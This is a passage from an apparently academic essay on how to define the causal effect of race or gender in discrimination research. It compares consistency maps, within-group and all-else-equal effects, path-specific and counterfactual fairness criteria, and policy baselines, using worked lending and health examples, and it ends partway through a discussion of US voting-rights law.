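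A map called an alignment, written τ, connects the two models. It sends crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. A map alone proves very little, since we can draw one between any two models. What matters is whether it is causally consistent. Take an intervention I on the detailed model. We can carry it out there and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and carry it out in the simpler model. The map is causally consistent if both routes always lead to the same place:

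τ(P_low(I)) = P_high(τ(I))

Here P_low(I) is the probability distribution over the detailed model's variables after the intervention, and P_high(τ(I)) is its counterpart in the simpler model. Repainting the crimson ball cyan stops the pecking, and so does switching "red" to "blue" in the simpler model, so both routes give the same result. If the bird pecked at crimson but not scarlet, the results would differ, because repainting a crimson ball scarlet would stop the pecking without changing the ball's colour in the simpler model.

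In this scheme, gender corresponds to "red", and names, pronouns, dress and schooling correspond to the shades. No single trait has to be necessary or sufficient, but if Andrew changes his name to Anne, adopts female pronouns, starts wearing skirts and enrols at a women's college, he has plausibly changed gender. "What if she had been a man?" means "What if enough of these traits had been different for the map to put her in the other category?" Race works the same way, with different traits.

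This answers the modularity objection without denying that names are part of gender. Weinberger avoided the objection by treating names as signals of a group. Mossé and colleagues worry that if a modeller calls every relevant trait a signal, no traits will be left to make up the group. Their own approach assumes that someone can list the traits that make up a group. They set aside the possibility that gender, race and class each partly make up the others, in which case there might be no lower-level traits to list.

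### When different changes give different results

An auditor could make a résumé look like a man's by changing "Anne" to "Andrew", or by replacing the women's college Barnard with Columbia. If the first change raises the callback rate by 2 percentage points and the second by 6, the map isn't causally consistent, and "the effect of gender" has at least two values.

Consistency can be approximate. Mossé and colleagues allow a map if the two routes always end up less than some distance ε apart. Someone then has to decide how small ε must be and how to combine the different effects into one. Mossé and colleagues point out that using the mean, the obvious choice, assumes the average experience is what matters. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued in 1989 that we should look instead at especially marginalised women, particularly Black women, which might be a reason to use the largest effect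 or a geometric mean.

For Maria, the nurse from the mining town, this choice determines whether being a woman has harmed her. She would earn $2,000 more if her sex had changed last year and $8,000 less if it had changed at birth. On average, she would earn $3,000 less as a man, so being a woman seems to have benefited her. If we take the largest gain instead, being a woman costs her $2,000. The geometric mean doesn't exist because one effect is positive and the other negative.

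The lender example has the same problem. Take an applicant from group B with a short record, who has a 30% chance of approval under the new model. If we move her to group A and she keeps her record, her chance stays at 30%. If we also give her the long record that most of A's members have, it rises to 90%. Effects of 0 and 60 points are too far apart to count as the same under any sensible ε. Tolbert describes the same kind of failure when comparing race with total cholesterol, and Mossé and colleagues leave open whether any plausible map for race or gender is even roughly consistent across many settings. They have shown that a group made up of other traits can be a cause, but this doesn't settle whether race is a useful variable in a given model, and often it may not be.

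Even with a consistent map, the auditor would still have to choose which people to compare. Changing "Andrew" to "Anne" on an engineer's résumé may produce a woman with an unusual career, but the auditor might want that comparison because she thinks women engineers should have the same chances as men. She might also send a man and a woman to interviews, both wearing skirts, to test how employers treat men who break the rules about dress. In a single modular model, holding the skirt fixed would imply that skirts are not part of gender, which is an odd assumption for this test. With two models, she can say that skirts are part of gender and that she is holding them fixed because this is the unfairness she cares about.

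Comparing people by group membership can also miss harm that comes from ideas about a group. If a boss fires every gentle employee because he considers gentleness effeminate, his ideas about women harm gentle men as well as gentle women.

### An effect of race without all else equal

Leavitt rejects the premise that an effect of race must be defined with all else held equal, and thinks that both Kohler-Hausmann and many of the researchers she criticises accept it. Working from this premise, Sen and Wasow study one racial cue at a time, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that race, understood as a social position, has no such effect.

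He starts with a decision, such as one a prosecutor makes after reading a file. The effect is the difference between how she would respond to a file about a Black man and how she would respond to a file about a different man who is white, so nobody's race changes. The two men can also differ in other ways. A white man arrested in Brownsville may be unexpected, but he is still white, because racial membership depends on actual or presumed descent, not neighbourhood. Any race can therefore appear with any neighbourhood and any criminal record, and each pair of files defines an effect.

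To get from many such effects to one number, let ȳ(z, v) be the average response to a file with group z and other traits v, over all the decisions in the study. Group z is 1 or 0, and Σ_v means adding up over every combination of the other traits. Then:

- all-else-equal effect = Σ_v [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)] ρ(v)
- within-group effect = Σ_v ȳ(1, v) q₁(v) − Σ_v ȳ(0, v) q₀(v)

The all-else-equal effect compares the groups at each combination of traits and then averages the differences, using one set of weights, ρ, for both groups. The within-group effect, which Leavitt calls the within-race effect, averages each group over its own typical traits, q₁ or q₀, and then compares the two averages. The two effects are equal if both groups have the same distribution of traits, or if the traits make no difference to the response.

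Mixed effects hold some traits fixed and let others vary by group. The weight on each combination is ρ(v_fixed) × q_z(v_free | v_fixed). In a study of police violence, for example, a researcher might hold fixed whether a civilian was openly carrying a weapon, since that could justify force. She would let dress and neighbourhood differ as they do between Black and white civilians in the same situation, since neither legally justifies force.

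### Josh Martin and Josué Martínez

Leavitt tests the distinction on a 2024 experiment by Zárate, Quezada-Llanes and Armenta, who asked a national sample of Hispanic adults to rate a fictional state representative. The researchers called him either Josh Martin, "who is White", or Josué Martínez, "who is Latino". Each respondent heard one recorded speech, either entirely in English or with two sentences in Spanish, which an actor spoke with an American accent in one recording and a native accent in another. The researchers used the same recordings for Martin and Martínez. Ratings ranged from 0 to 1 and combined trust, liking, feeling represented and willingness to vote for him.

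Leavitt got realistic weights from the accents of 126 US House candidates who aired advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of the Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |
| Common weight for both groups | 48% | 52% |

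Reading down either column, the candidate's ethnicity makes almost no difference. Reading across, respondents clearly prefer the native accent, whoever has it. The two effects follow from the same four ratings:

- all-else-equal effect: 0.48 × (0.49 − 0.49) + 0.52 × (0.62 − 0.63) ≈ −0.01
- within-group effect: (0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) ≈ 0.10

The 95% confidence interval is −0.05 to 0.03 for the all-else-equal effect and 0.04 to 0.15 for the within-group effect. Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters reward a Hispanic candidate, provided he speaks Spanish the way Hispanic candidates usually do.

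A sceptic would say that these voters reward an accent. On this view, Josh Martin gets the same reward if he has learned to speak like a native, and the within-group effect is positive only because few Anglo politicians have. Leavitt's reading requires accent to be part of what makes someone Hispanic to these voters, and the experiment offers some support for that. When the recordings were in English, 8% of respondents thought the Anglo candidate was Hispanic, compared with 35% when they were in native-accented Spanish. But we would also expect this result if accent were only evidence of ethnicity.

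The null result is also limited because both estimates leave out the English speeches. For those speeches, respondents rated a candidate they perceived as Hispanic 0.14 points higher than one they perceived as white. A common weighting that gave English a substantial share would therefore have produced a positive all-else-equal effect too.

### Two meanings of "confounding"

Researchers usually defend the all-else-equal design as the only way to avoid confounding. Leavitt replies that they use "confounding" to mean two different things. Suppose prosecutors in heavily policed boroughs read more files about Black arrestees and are also quicker to charge arrestees of any race. A comparison of average charging rates would then mix the effect of the files with differences between the prosecutors. Assigning files to prosecutors at random solves this kind of confounding.

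Race is also correlated with neighbourhood and criminal record, and researchers call this confounding too. They remove it by making each combination of traits equally likely to appear with either race. But Leavitt proves that random assignment recovers any of the effects without this step, as long as every combination the researcher wants to count appears in some files, because the researcher can reweight the averages afterwards. The extra step only selects the all-else-equal effect, and few researchers seem to select it deliberately. Leavitt cites a review of conjoint experiments, which vary many traits at once. In 88% of the articles, every value of a trait was equally likely, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for the probabilities they used.

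Researchers have less choice in studies that change only a name, because the name may alter what an employer thinks about class as well as race. Rose's calculation, in which a 3-point gap became 5 points among the 60% of employers who noticed the racial signal, seemed to fail if the name also changed beliefs about class. Leavitt shows that the 5 points can still be interpreted as the effect of perceived race together with whatever else the name suggests to the employers who notice. The main extra requirement is that employers who miss the racial signal infer nothing else from the name either.

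### Three answers for the lender

Under the lender's new model, the all-else-equal effect of belonging to group B is zero, because applicants with the same record have the same chance of approval. The within-group effect is (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30) − (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30) = 54 − 78 = −24, or 24 points against B.

Suppose we also know applicants' incomes, which the new model does not use. Group A has 600 higher earners, all with long records, and 400 lower earners, half of them with long records. Group B has 400 higher earners, of whom 70% have long records, and 600 lower earners, of whom 20% do. The new model approves 90% of A's higher earners and 72% of B's, and 60% of A's lower earners and 42% of B's. The gap is 18 points at both income levels, so a mixed effect that holds income fixed but not record length is 18 points against B.

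| What we hold fixed | Effect against B under the old rule | Effect against B under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Income and record length | 0 points | 0 points |
| Income only | 6 points | 18 points |
| Neither | 8 points | 24 points |

The 24-point figure may not really be an effect of belonging to B. Leavitt rightly insists that within-group effects are causal, because they come from how the same decision-makers would respond to different files. This matters when some loan officers are stricter than others and see different applicants. But this lender uses one model for everyone, so if we weight its decisions by the records of its actual applicants, the within-group effect is just the gap in approval rates, which can be found by counting.

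The formula also counts every trait on the researcher's list, whether or not it has anything to do with being a member. A judge might sentence people only by the seriousness of their crimes. If the men she sentences have committed worse crimes on average, the within-group effect of being a man is a longer sentence, but few people would say that she punishes men for being men. Leavitt's framework takes the list of traits as given, so it provides no way to decide whether a credit record is tied to group membership, like an accent, or separate from it, like the seriousness of a crime.

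The within-group effect also doesn't identify anyone who lost a loan because of her membership. The new model turns down 460 applicants from B. If B's records were as long as A's, it would approve 240 more of B's applicants, but the calculation doesn't show which ones. An account of harm because of membership has to apply to individuals. The all-else-equal comparison is better suited to that, even though no one counts as a victim under it here.

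Leavitt's method is also limited in which groups it can cover. It works for race because descent determines who belongs to a race, whatever their other traits. But Haslanger's definition of "woman" makes subordination a condition of membership, so no file could describe a woman whom nobody subordinates. Likewise, no file could describe a blind person with normal eyesight.

### Where the moral choice comes in

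Leavitt offers several ways to decide what to hold fixed but doesn't rank them. Someone who thinks race is only a label has reason to hold everything else fixed, while someone who thinks it is a social position has reason to let the traits that belong to that position vary. A researcher who wants to know how discrimination works might hold one trait fixed to block one mechanism. Others hold fixed whatever they think justifies unequal treatment. For example, some health researchers hold medical need fixed but not income.

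These grounds can conflict. A lender might accept that short records are part of B's social position and still think they justify caution. It would then hold record length fixed and report zero, while a critic who accepted the same theory of race would report 24 points. They disagree about what a bank may fairly count against people, and more data on loans wouldn't settle this question.

Researchers also have to choose the weights. In one of Leavitt's examples, 60% of Black arrestees have both a disadvantaged neighbourhood and a long criminal record, while 60% of white arrestees have neither. Only 35% of each group have exactly one of the two. An all-else-equal comparison can use only that 35%, ignoring most people, or it can give weight to files that are rare in one group. Within-group weights avoid this problem, but researchers still have to decide whether the weights should describe real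 arrestees or the typical arrestee people imagine.

Mossé and colleagues need moral judgement to combine conflicting effects, to decide how much inconsistency is tolerable, and to choose which people to compare. The map depends on a theory of what the group is, which is at least partly a factual matter.

Much of this is what the critics asked for. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't think tests for discrimination are impossible. They want researchers to defend a sociological theory of what race is and a moral theory of fair treatment, instead of hiding both behind statistics. The remaining disagreement is about whether values also enter into the causal finding. Leavitt says they don't, once someone has chosen the estimand, and the campaign experiment supports him, because people who disagree about what it means to be Hispanic can still agree on all four ratings and on both calculations.

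All of these measures compare B with A, though, which limits what they can show about harm to B. The within-group effect grew from 8 points to 24 when the lender changed its model, but 12 of the 16 extra points came from A's gains and only 4 from B's losses. If the lender had instead chosen a model that approved 94% of applicants with long records and 34% of those with short ones, it would have approved 82% of A and 58% of B. The within-group effect would again have been 24 points, but B would have received the same number of loans as under the old rule.

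## Can harm be traced along the paths from group to outcome?

Membership in a group can affect a decision along several paths, and people object to some paths more than others. An employer may reject women for being women, or may reject more women than men because fewer women have a licence to drive heavy lorries. Some computer scientists who work on fairness therefore define discrimination one path at a time. They draw a causal graph, decide which paths from group to outcome are unfair, and measure how much of the effect travels along those paths.

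### Splitting an effect

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which dates from 2001, contains the standard definitions. Let X be the supposed cause, with 0 as its reference value and 1 as the alternative. Y is the outcome, and Z is a mediator, meaning a variable on a path between X and Y. Z(1) is the value the mediator would take if X were 1, and Y(1, z) is the outcome if X were 1 and the mediator were z. E means an average. Then:

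- controlled direct effect = E[Y(1, z)] − E[Y(0, z)]
- natural direct effect = E[Y(1, Z(0))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]
- natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, Z(1))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

Pearl's example is a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when she is on the drug, and the drug cures her only if she takes aspirin. If we fix her aspirin at some dose, the drug cures her, so it has a controlled direct effect. If we leave her aspirin at the level she would take without the drug, which is none, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. (Robins and Greenland had already defined this quantity in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).)

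The natural indirect effect is zero too, because aspirin alone doesn't cure her, yet the total effect of the drug is a cure. The same can happen in hiring. Suppose only women take career breaks, and an employer marks applicants down for a break only if they are women. With men as the reference group, both natural effects are zero, because a man's outcome doesn't change if the employer treats his unbroken career as a woman's or if he is given a career break. An auditor who reported only those two numbers would miss the discrimination. She would find it by using women as the reference group, because a woman with a break would get the job if the employer treated her application as a man's.

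With several mediators, a modeller can choose which arrows in the graph transmit the change in X, while every other arrow carries the value it would have had under the reference. The resulting change in Y is a path-specific effect. Pearl warns that such effects can be hard to estimate. In some graphs, a modeller could not determine the effect along a given path even with unlimited data and no hidden common causes.

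### From counterfactual fairness to fair paths

In *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), every path from group to decision counts as unfair. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if each person would have had the same chance of each decision as a member of another group:

P(Y(1) = y | X = 0, Z = z) = P(Y(0) = y | X = 0, Z = z)

Here Y is the decision and Z is everything else the decision-maker observes about the person. To check the condition, a modeller infers the person's background from her data, changes her group in the model, and then recalculates everything that group membership affects. A simple way to meet the condition is to base the decision only on traits that group membership doesn't affect.

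Leaving out group membership isn't enough. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that race. If the insurer knows each driver's race, it can allow for the difference in taste and work out how strongly a red car indicates aggression. The standard is also very demanding. Even a lender that could foresee every default would fail it if some applicants defaulted because they had lost their jobs to prejudice.

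Other definitions allow some paths and forbid others:

- Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, let a modeller label some variables "resolving", which makes influence through them acceptable, and others proxies, which makes it suspect.
- Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, fit a model as close to the data as possible while keeping the effect along unfair paths within chosen limits.
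- Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct a mediator on an unfair path instead of discarding the information in it.
- Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, split an observed gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts, and use the legal idea of business necessity to decide which parts count as discrimination.

Counterfactual fairness is the special case in which all the paths are unfair, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows.

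Suppose past refusals have cut the average length of credit records in group B from 10 years to 6. Under Chiappa and Gillam's correction, a lender would treat an applicant from B with a 7-year record as if she had 11 years, because her record is one year longer than her group's average. Nabi and Shpitser's method would average over records instead, and so lose the information that hers is longer than average for her group. But a lender using Chiappa and Gillam's correction has to know who belongs to B, and it treats two people with 7-year records differently if only one of them is from B. It would therefore fail the test of changing only the group on an application.

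### Twenty-four points along one path

The original lending example has only one path, from group to record length to approval. With A as the reference group, the new model's effects in percentage points are:

- natural direct effect = 0.8 × (90 − 90) + 0.2 × (30 − 30) = 0
- natural indirect effect = 90 × (0.4 − 0.8) + 30 × (0.6 − 0.2) = −24

All 24 points run through the credit record, so the verdict depends on whether that path is fair. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two defaults for an auditor who hasn't decided. A sceptical auditor treats every path as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it, and would report 24 points. A benevolent auditor accepts every path that doesn't go through a proxy, and would report zero.

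*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) describes a similar range of standards for prediction. If no path counts as a business necessity, a fair model should give both groups nearly equal average predictions. As more paths count as necessary, the standard moves towards equally reliable predictions for each group, even if the averages differ.

With a more detailed graph, the answer can fall between 0 and 24 points. Long records are 40 percentage points more common in A than in B. Suppose past refusals account for 30 of those points, and the other 10 arise because B's members are younger. A long record raises the chance of approval by 60 points, so 0.6 × 30 = 18 points of the approval gap run through past refusals and 6 through age. Someone could reasonably call the first path unfair and the second fair, which would make the answer 18.

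A path might also be fair only up to a point. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes weak from strong business necessity. Under the weak version, a decision may reproduce a disparity in the real outcome but not enlarge it. Suppose applicants with long records are 20 points more likely to repay. The difference in records would then justify a gap of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, which is what the old rule produced. The remaining 16 points under the new model would come from giving records too much weight. This is more informative than classifying the path as fair or unfair, but it requires evidence about repayment that the original example doesn't include.

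### Does this avoid changing anyone's group?

Standard path-specific effects don't avoid the manipulation problem, because their formulas still change a person's group membership, and even change it for one part of her life but not another. Y(1, Z(0)) describes an applicant whom the lender treats as a member of B but who has the record she would have had as a member of A. Even an experimenter who could assign groups could not be sure of producing this applicant, because finding out what record she would have in A requires raising her in A, and then it is too late to raise her in B.

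Nabi and Shpitser mention a case where such a mixture does make sense. Smoking exposes people to both smoke and nicotine, and a nicotine patch delivers only the nicotine. Perhaps race also has separable parts, such as the name an employer reads and the conditions that shaped an applicant's schooling. But then we still have to decide what belongs in the bundle, as with Sen and Wasow's bundle of sticks.

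Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that interventions on race or gender are hard to conceive. They intervene on proxies instead, and define proxy discrimination as a change in predictions caused by changing a proxy's value. The lender fails this test if record length is a proxy for B, since changing a short record to a long one raises the chance of approval. Otherwise, the test does not apply to record length. The test doesn't require changing anyone's group, but its result depends on which features are chosen as proxies.

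Pearl also interprets his formulas in practical terms that don't require changing anyone's sex. He interprets the natural direct effect as the change in men's hiring if employers were told to treat men's applications as though they were women's. He interprets the natural indirect effect as the change in men's hiring if training gave men the same distribution of qualifications as women. An employer could carry out the first policy, and a training college could at least attempt the second.

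### Equalising a mediator

The training example suggests asking instead how much of a gap between two groups would remain if both had the same distribution of some mediator. VanderWeele and Robinson's *Rejoinder* (2014) explains that they wanted to interpret race estimates causally without supposing any intervention on race. In their approach, race only identifies whose socioeconomic status would change.

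We can do this for income with the earlier lending figures. If B's applicants had A's income distribution, and the mix of records at each income level in B stayed the same, the new model would approve 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 42 = 60% of them. The gap with A would fall from 24 points to 18.

That answer depends on when the incomes change. Raising B's incomes today would not immediately lengthen B's credit records, and the model doesn't use income, so the gap would at first stay at 24 points. The figure of 18 applies if incomes change early enough in people's lives for their records to grow. VanderWeele and Robinson likewise stress that the meaning of a race estimate depends on whether researchers adjust for socioeconomic status early or late in life. Maria's salary as a man was ambiguous for a similar reason, but it is much easier to specify when a government would transfer money than when a nurse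 would have become a man.

Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, develops the approach for medicine. He considers patients with high blood pressure, and supposes that doctors are less ready to intensify treatment for Black patients. Under his hypothetical intervention, G, each Black patient receives a treatment decision drawn at random from those for white patients of the same age and sex, with the same blood pressure and diabetes status. If Y is 1 for patients whose blood pressure is still too high after six months, then, leaving aside any adjustment of the outcomes for age and sex:

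- gap that remains = E[Y(G) | Black] − E[Y | white]
- reduction in the gap = E[Y | Black] − E[Y(G) | Black]

Race appears only after the vertical bar, where it determines whose outcomes to average. The reduction compares the same Black patients under two ways of making treatment decisions and doesn't involve white patients' outcomes. Even Holland could accept this comparison.

### Which differences are allowable?

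Jackson deliberately leaves education and insurance out of the matching. If doctors treat uninsured patients less intensively and more Black patients are uninsured, matching on insurance would preserve that difference in treatment. He follows the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, which defines a healthcare disparity as any difference in services that doesn't come from differences in health needs or preferences. A difference that comes from income or insurance therefore counts as a disparity.

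Suppose white patients average 10 doctor visits a year and Black patients average 7. If the two groups had the same needs and preferences, Black patients would average 8. The one visit explained by needs and preferences is allowable, so the disparity is 2 visits. If Black patients also had the same incomes as white patients, they would average 9.5. A researcher who held needs, preferences and income fixed would report a gap of only half a visit, because she would have removed the 1.5 visits due to lower incomes.

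What counts as allowable can depend on the purpose of the measurement. Jackson points out that Black patients are typically younger than white patients, and that blood pressure is harder to control in older people. A comparison that ignored age would therefore hide part of an unjust gap. Whether to adjust for other illnesses is harder to decide. Unequal access to care may have caused them, which is a reason not to adjust. But if a regulator ranked clinics without that adjustment, clinics that served sicker patients would score worse, and some might start to avoid such patients.

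A credit record could be classed with either medical need or insurance. It resembles medical need because lenders use it to judge whether a loan is suitable, and it resembles insurance because past exclusion may have produced it. The Institute of Medicine's definition works better than most because people largely agree about what medical care is for, whereas they agree less about what a bank owes to people whom other banks turned away.

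### Who decides which paths are fair?

Nabi and Shpitser say that whether a path is fair depends on the domain. A fitness test may be a fair reason to hire more men as builders, but not as accountants. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, similarly treats the path from group to ability to exam answer as permissible when the aim is to find biased questions, but someone who wanted to know whether schools had failed one group would object to the same path.

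Hu thinks sorting paths leaves too much undecided. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), she imagines Jamal, a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school, and asks who his white counterpart is. He could be a white pupil at the same school with a 3.7, or with a 3.9 if we adjust for that school's racial gap. He could also be a white pupil with a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby, if we adjust for the national gap. The gaps are equally real, so we can't choose between them on causal facts alone. The lender would face the same problem with its 7-year record, which might become 11 years after a national adjustment and 9 after a local one.

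She also argues that the method is circular. If its results match our moral judgments, we say we sorted the paths correctly, and if they don't, we sort the paths again. She doubts that the causal model adds much.

This seems too pessimistic, because people's moral judgments often depend on causal facts. The lower admission rate for women at Berkeley looked worse before anyone knew that it disappeared within departments. Someone who learned this might then ask why women applied to crowded departments, or why the university gave those departments so few places. The graph changes which of the university's actions we should examine, though it doesn't settle whether it acted wrongly. Hu is more convincing about counterparts. Calculating an applicant's corrected grade to two decimal places suggests more precision than the choice of adjustment can support.

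### When the path is part of the group

A thick constructivist might say that having a short record is part of belonging to B. If so, the graph shouldn't have an arrow from B to the record, because the record isn't an effect of B. It would then make no sense to split the effect of B into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through the record.

Equalising the mediator largely survives this objection. We can list the 1,000 applicants whom people now classify as B, give them A's mix of records, and calculate that the new model would approve them as often as it approves A's applicants. This might change what it means to belong to B, but we can still follow the same 1,000 people. The objection only stops us from calling the 24 points an effect of their membership.

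The calculation assumes that the lender keeps treating records the same way. If a government scheme gave nearly everyone a long record, record length might predict repayment less well, and the lender might stop rewarding it. Modularity can therefore fail for credit records as well as for race, although for credit records a pilot scheme could test whether it holds.

### When the graph is wrong

The 24-point indirect effect also assumes that membership in B influences credit records. Suppose that most of B's members come from a remote region with few banks, and that members of A from that region have equally short records. An applicant from B would then probably have had a short record even as a member of A. The indirect effect would be close to zero, even with the same approval figures, and Plečko and Bareinboim would call the gap spurious. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion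 based only on observed data can generally determine whether a prediction contains discrimination of the kind they define, because different graphs can produce the same data.

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Humility* that the choice of algorithm can change which paths are found. They ran three algorithms for learning causal graphs on a standard dataset about who earns more than $50,000 a year. The first found a direct path from sex to salary and several indirect ones, including through marital status and working hours. The second found a direct path from sex but no path at all from race. The third could establish a path only from marital status. An auditor who had run only the second might have reported that race does not affect pay.

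Historical records and the order of events can rule out many causal graphs, so automatic discovery is the hardest test for them. Zanna and colleagues accept this, and ask auditors to record whether each claim is stable, sensitive to assumptions, or unresolved. At the lender, the claim that the model treats equal records equally is stable, because anyone with access can check it. The claim that past refusals explain 30 points of the difference in records would need evidence from the banks' files.

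Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, also find that some claims survive when others fail. They divide the variance in an outcome among several factors by adding one factor at a time, so each factor's share depends on the order. If we add group first, it accounts for 6.4% of the variance in the new model's approvals, and record length accounts for another 32.1%. If we add record length first, it accounts for the full 38.5% and group for nothing. Saarela and Karvanen treat the order as part of the question, and put a trait before group if they regard it as allowable. (A share of variance has no sign, however, so it can't show which group is worse off.)

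The main example covers patients' social group, their medical condition, the hospital they attend, and whether they get timely care. Suppose a hidden factor affects both the patients' condition and the timeliness of their care. If condition comes before group in the order, the share for group no longer has a causal interpretation. The share for hospitals still does if the hidden factor doesn't also influence which hospital patients attend. A health authority could therefore learn how much its hospitals contribute to differences in care without knowing the effect of belonging to any group.

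## Can harm to a group be defined while its membership stays as it is?

The simplest definition of harm to a group changes the policy and leaves the people as they are, much as a health authority can change its hospitals without changing its patients. The policy is the cause, and the group only determines whose outcomes to average. If G is group membership, p is a policy and q is an alternative to it, then:

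- policy effect on group g = E[Y(p) | G = g] − E[Y(q) | G = g]

Y(p) is the outcome a person would have under policy p. If higher outcomes are better, p harms the group relative to q when the result is negative. As in Jackson's formulas, the group appears only after the vertical bar, so nobody's membership changes. The formula assumes that the same people belong to the group under both policies.

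The policy effect of the lender's switch is 54% − 58% = −4 percentage points for group B (the 40 lost approvals) and 78% − 66% = +12 points for group A. An auditor with access to the old rule and the new model could run both on the same 2,000 files, and would need almost no statistics to measure the effect.

Epidemiologists would call group membership an effect modifier here, because the effect of the switch differs between groups. In *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (2009), VanderWeele distinguishes effect modification, which requires only one intervention, from interaction, which concerns the joint effect of two. To claim an interaction between the model and membership in B, we would have to say what happens when somebody changes both, and the problems with changing a person's group would return.

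An effect modifier need not cause the effect to differ. A drug that works better in older patients will also work better, on average, in patients with grey hair, but dyeing their hair wouldn't make the drug less effective. At the lender, the switch raises the chance of approval by 20 points for anyone with a long record and lowers it by 20 points for anyone with a short one. B's average chance of approval therefore changes by 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 20 = −4 points, and A's by 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 points. These averages differ only because the groups have different mixes of records.

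### Choosing policies by what they do to groups

*Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impacts* (Kusner, Russell, Loftus and Silva, 2019) studies how an authority with a limited budget should distribute something useful, with New York City schools as the example. Its model compares policies without changing anyone's race, and it allows for spillovers, such as a new course at one school that pupils from nearby schools can also take. The paper then adds a constraint to stop the benefits from going mainly to people whose race already gives them an advantage. Under the chosen decisions, nobody may do better, by more than a set amount, than they would have done as a member of another racial group. This constraint compares the same person's outcomes under different races, which the rest of the method avoids.

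*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021), by Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, presents a method that estimates separately how each group would respond to an intervention, then looks for the interventions that would most reduce the gap between groups within a budget. The method uses group membership only to determine which estimate applies to each person, so it does not require changing anyone's membership.

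Suppose a charity can give long records to 100 applicants who have short ones. Under the new model, this raises each applicant's chance of approval by 60 percentage points, so the scheme produces 60 more approvals whichever group the applicants come from. The gap between the groups falls from 24 points to 18 if all the places go to B, but rises to 30 if they all go to A. The method would therefore select B, and applying it doesn't require knowing what any applicant would have been like in the other group.

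However, the lender could also close the gap by refusing 240 of the applicants from A that it now approves, which would not help B.

### Harmed compared with what?

The policy effect depends on the alternative q, but the formula doesn't determine which alternative to use. The figure of −40 is based on treating the old rule as the right comparison, and there are at least three other candidates.

One baseline is no policy, which here means a lender that makes no loans. Another is the best policy available. Suppose the lender could have bought a model that also counts rent payments and would have approved 800 applicants from A and 620 from B with no more defaults. A third is a just arrangement. If past refusals account for 30 of the 40 points by which A leads B in long records, then without those refusals B would have 700 long records and 300 short ones, and the lender's new model would approve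 630 + 90 = 720 of B's applicants.

| Baseline | B's approvals under the baseline | Effect of the new model on B | Effect of the new model on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lending | 0 | +540 | +780 |
| The old rule | 580 | −40 | +120 |
| The model that counts rent | 620 | −80 | −20 |
| No past refusals | 720 | −180 | 0 |

The new model either greatly benefits or greatly harms B, although 540 of B's applicants get loans in every row.

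Comparing with no lending is too lenient, since almost any lender would pass. It may also be inaccurate, because without the lender some applicants would presumably borrow elsewhere. Comparing with the old rule isolates the effect of the switch, which is usually what we want to know when a lender changes its rule. But this comparison leaves the old rule itself unexamined, so if a lender had always refused everyone in B and kept refusing them, the policy effect on B would be zero each time.

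The best available policy seems a fairer standard, but which policy is best depends on the group. Approving every applicant from B would be best for B. If that policy counts as available, nearly every lending policy harms B, and by the same reasoning nearly every policy harms A too. The model that counts rent is a sensible comparison only because it adds nothing to the lender's losses from defaults, so someone has to decide which costs make an alternative unavailable.

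Unlike the other rows, the last row keeps the lender's model the same and changes history, so the 180 missing loans are not an effect of the switch. They may still be a good reason for someone to compensate B. This baseline also requires a view about which past events were unjust and how far their effects reached.

This looks like Rubin's complaint about Maria, since the size of the harm is undefined until someone specifies the alternative. But a lending rule is much easier to specify than a life as a man, because anyone can write down the old rule and run it. People can agree on what each row contains even if they disagree about which row matters.

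### Two baselines in American voting law

American courts have argued about baselines of this kind for decades. A state can draw electoral districts that weaken a minority's votes without stopping anyone from voting, which lawyers call vote dilution.

Suppose a state has five districts with 1,000 voters each. Of the 5,000 voters, 2,000 belong to a racial minority. In every district, the minority voters all support one candidate and the other voters all support another. If the map puts 400 minority voters in every district, their candidates lose all five seats. If it puts 700 in each of two districts and 200 in each of the other three, their candidates win two. Compared with the second map, the first deprives the minority of two seats, even though everyone has the same race and casts the same vote under both.

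Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 prohibits voting practices that result in a denial or abridgement of the right to vote because of race. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the challengers objected to districts that each elected several members. The Court required them to prove that this structure worked to "minimize or cancel out" their ability to elect the candidates they preferred. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) lists the three preconditions that came out of the case:

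- The minority is large and compact enough to be a majority in a single-member district.
- The minority is politically cohesive.
- The white majority votes as a bloc, so that it can usually defeat the minority's preferred candidate.

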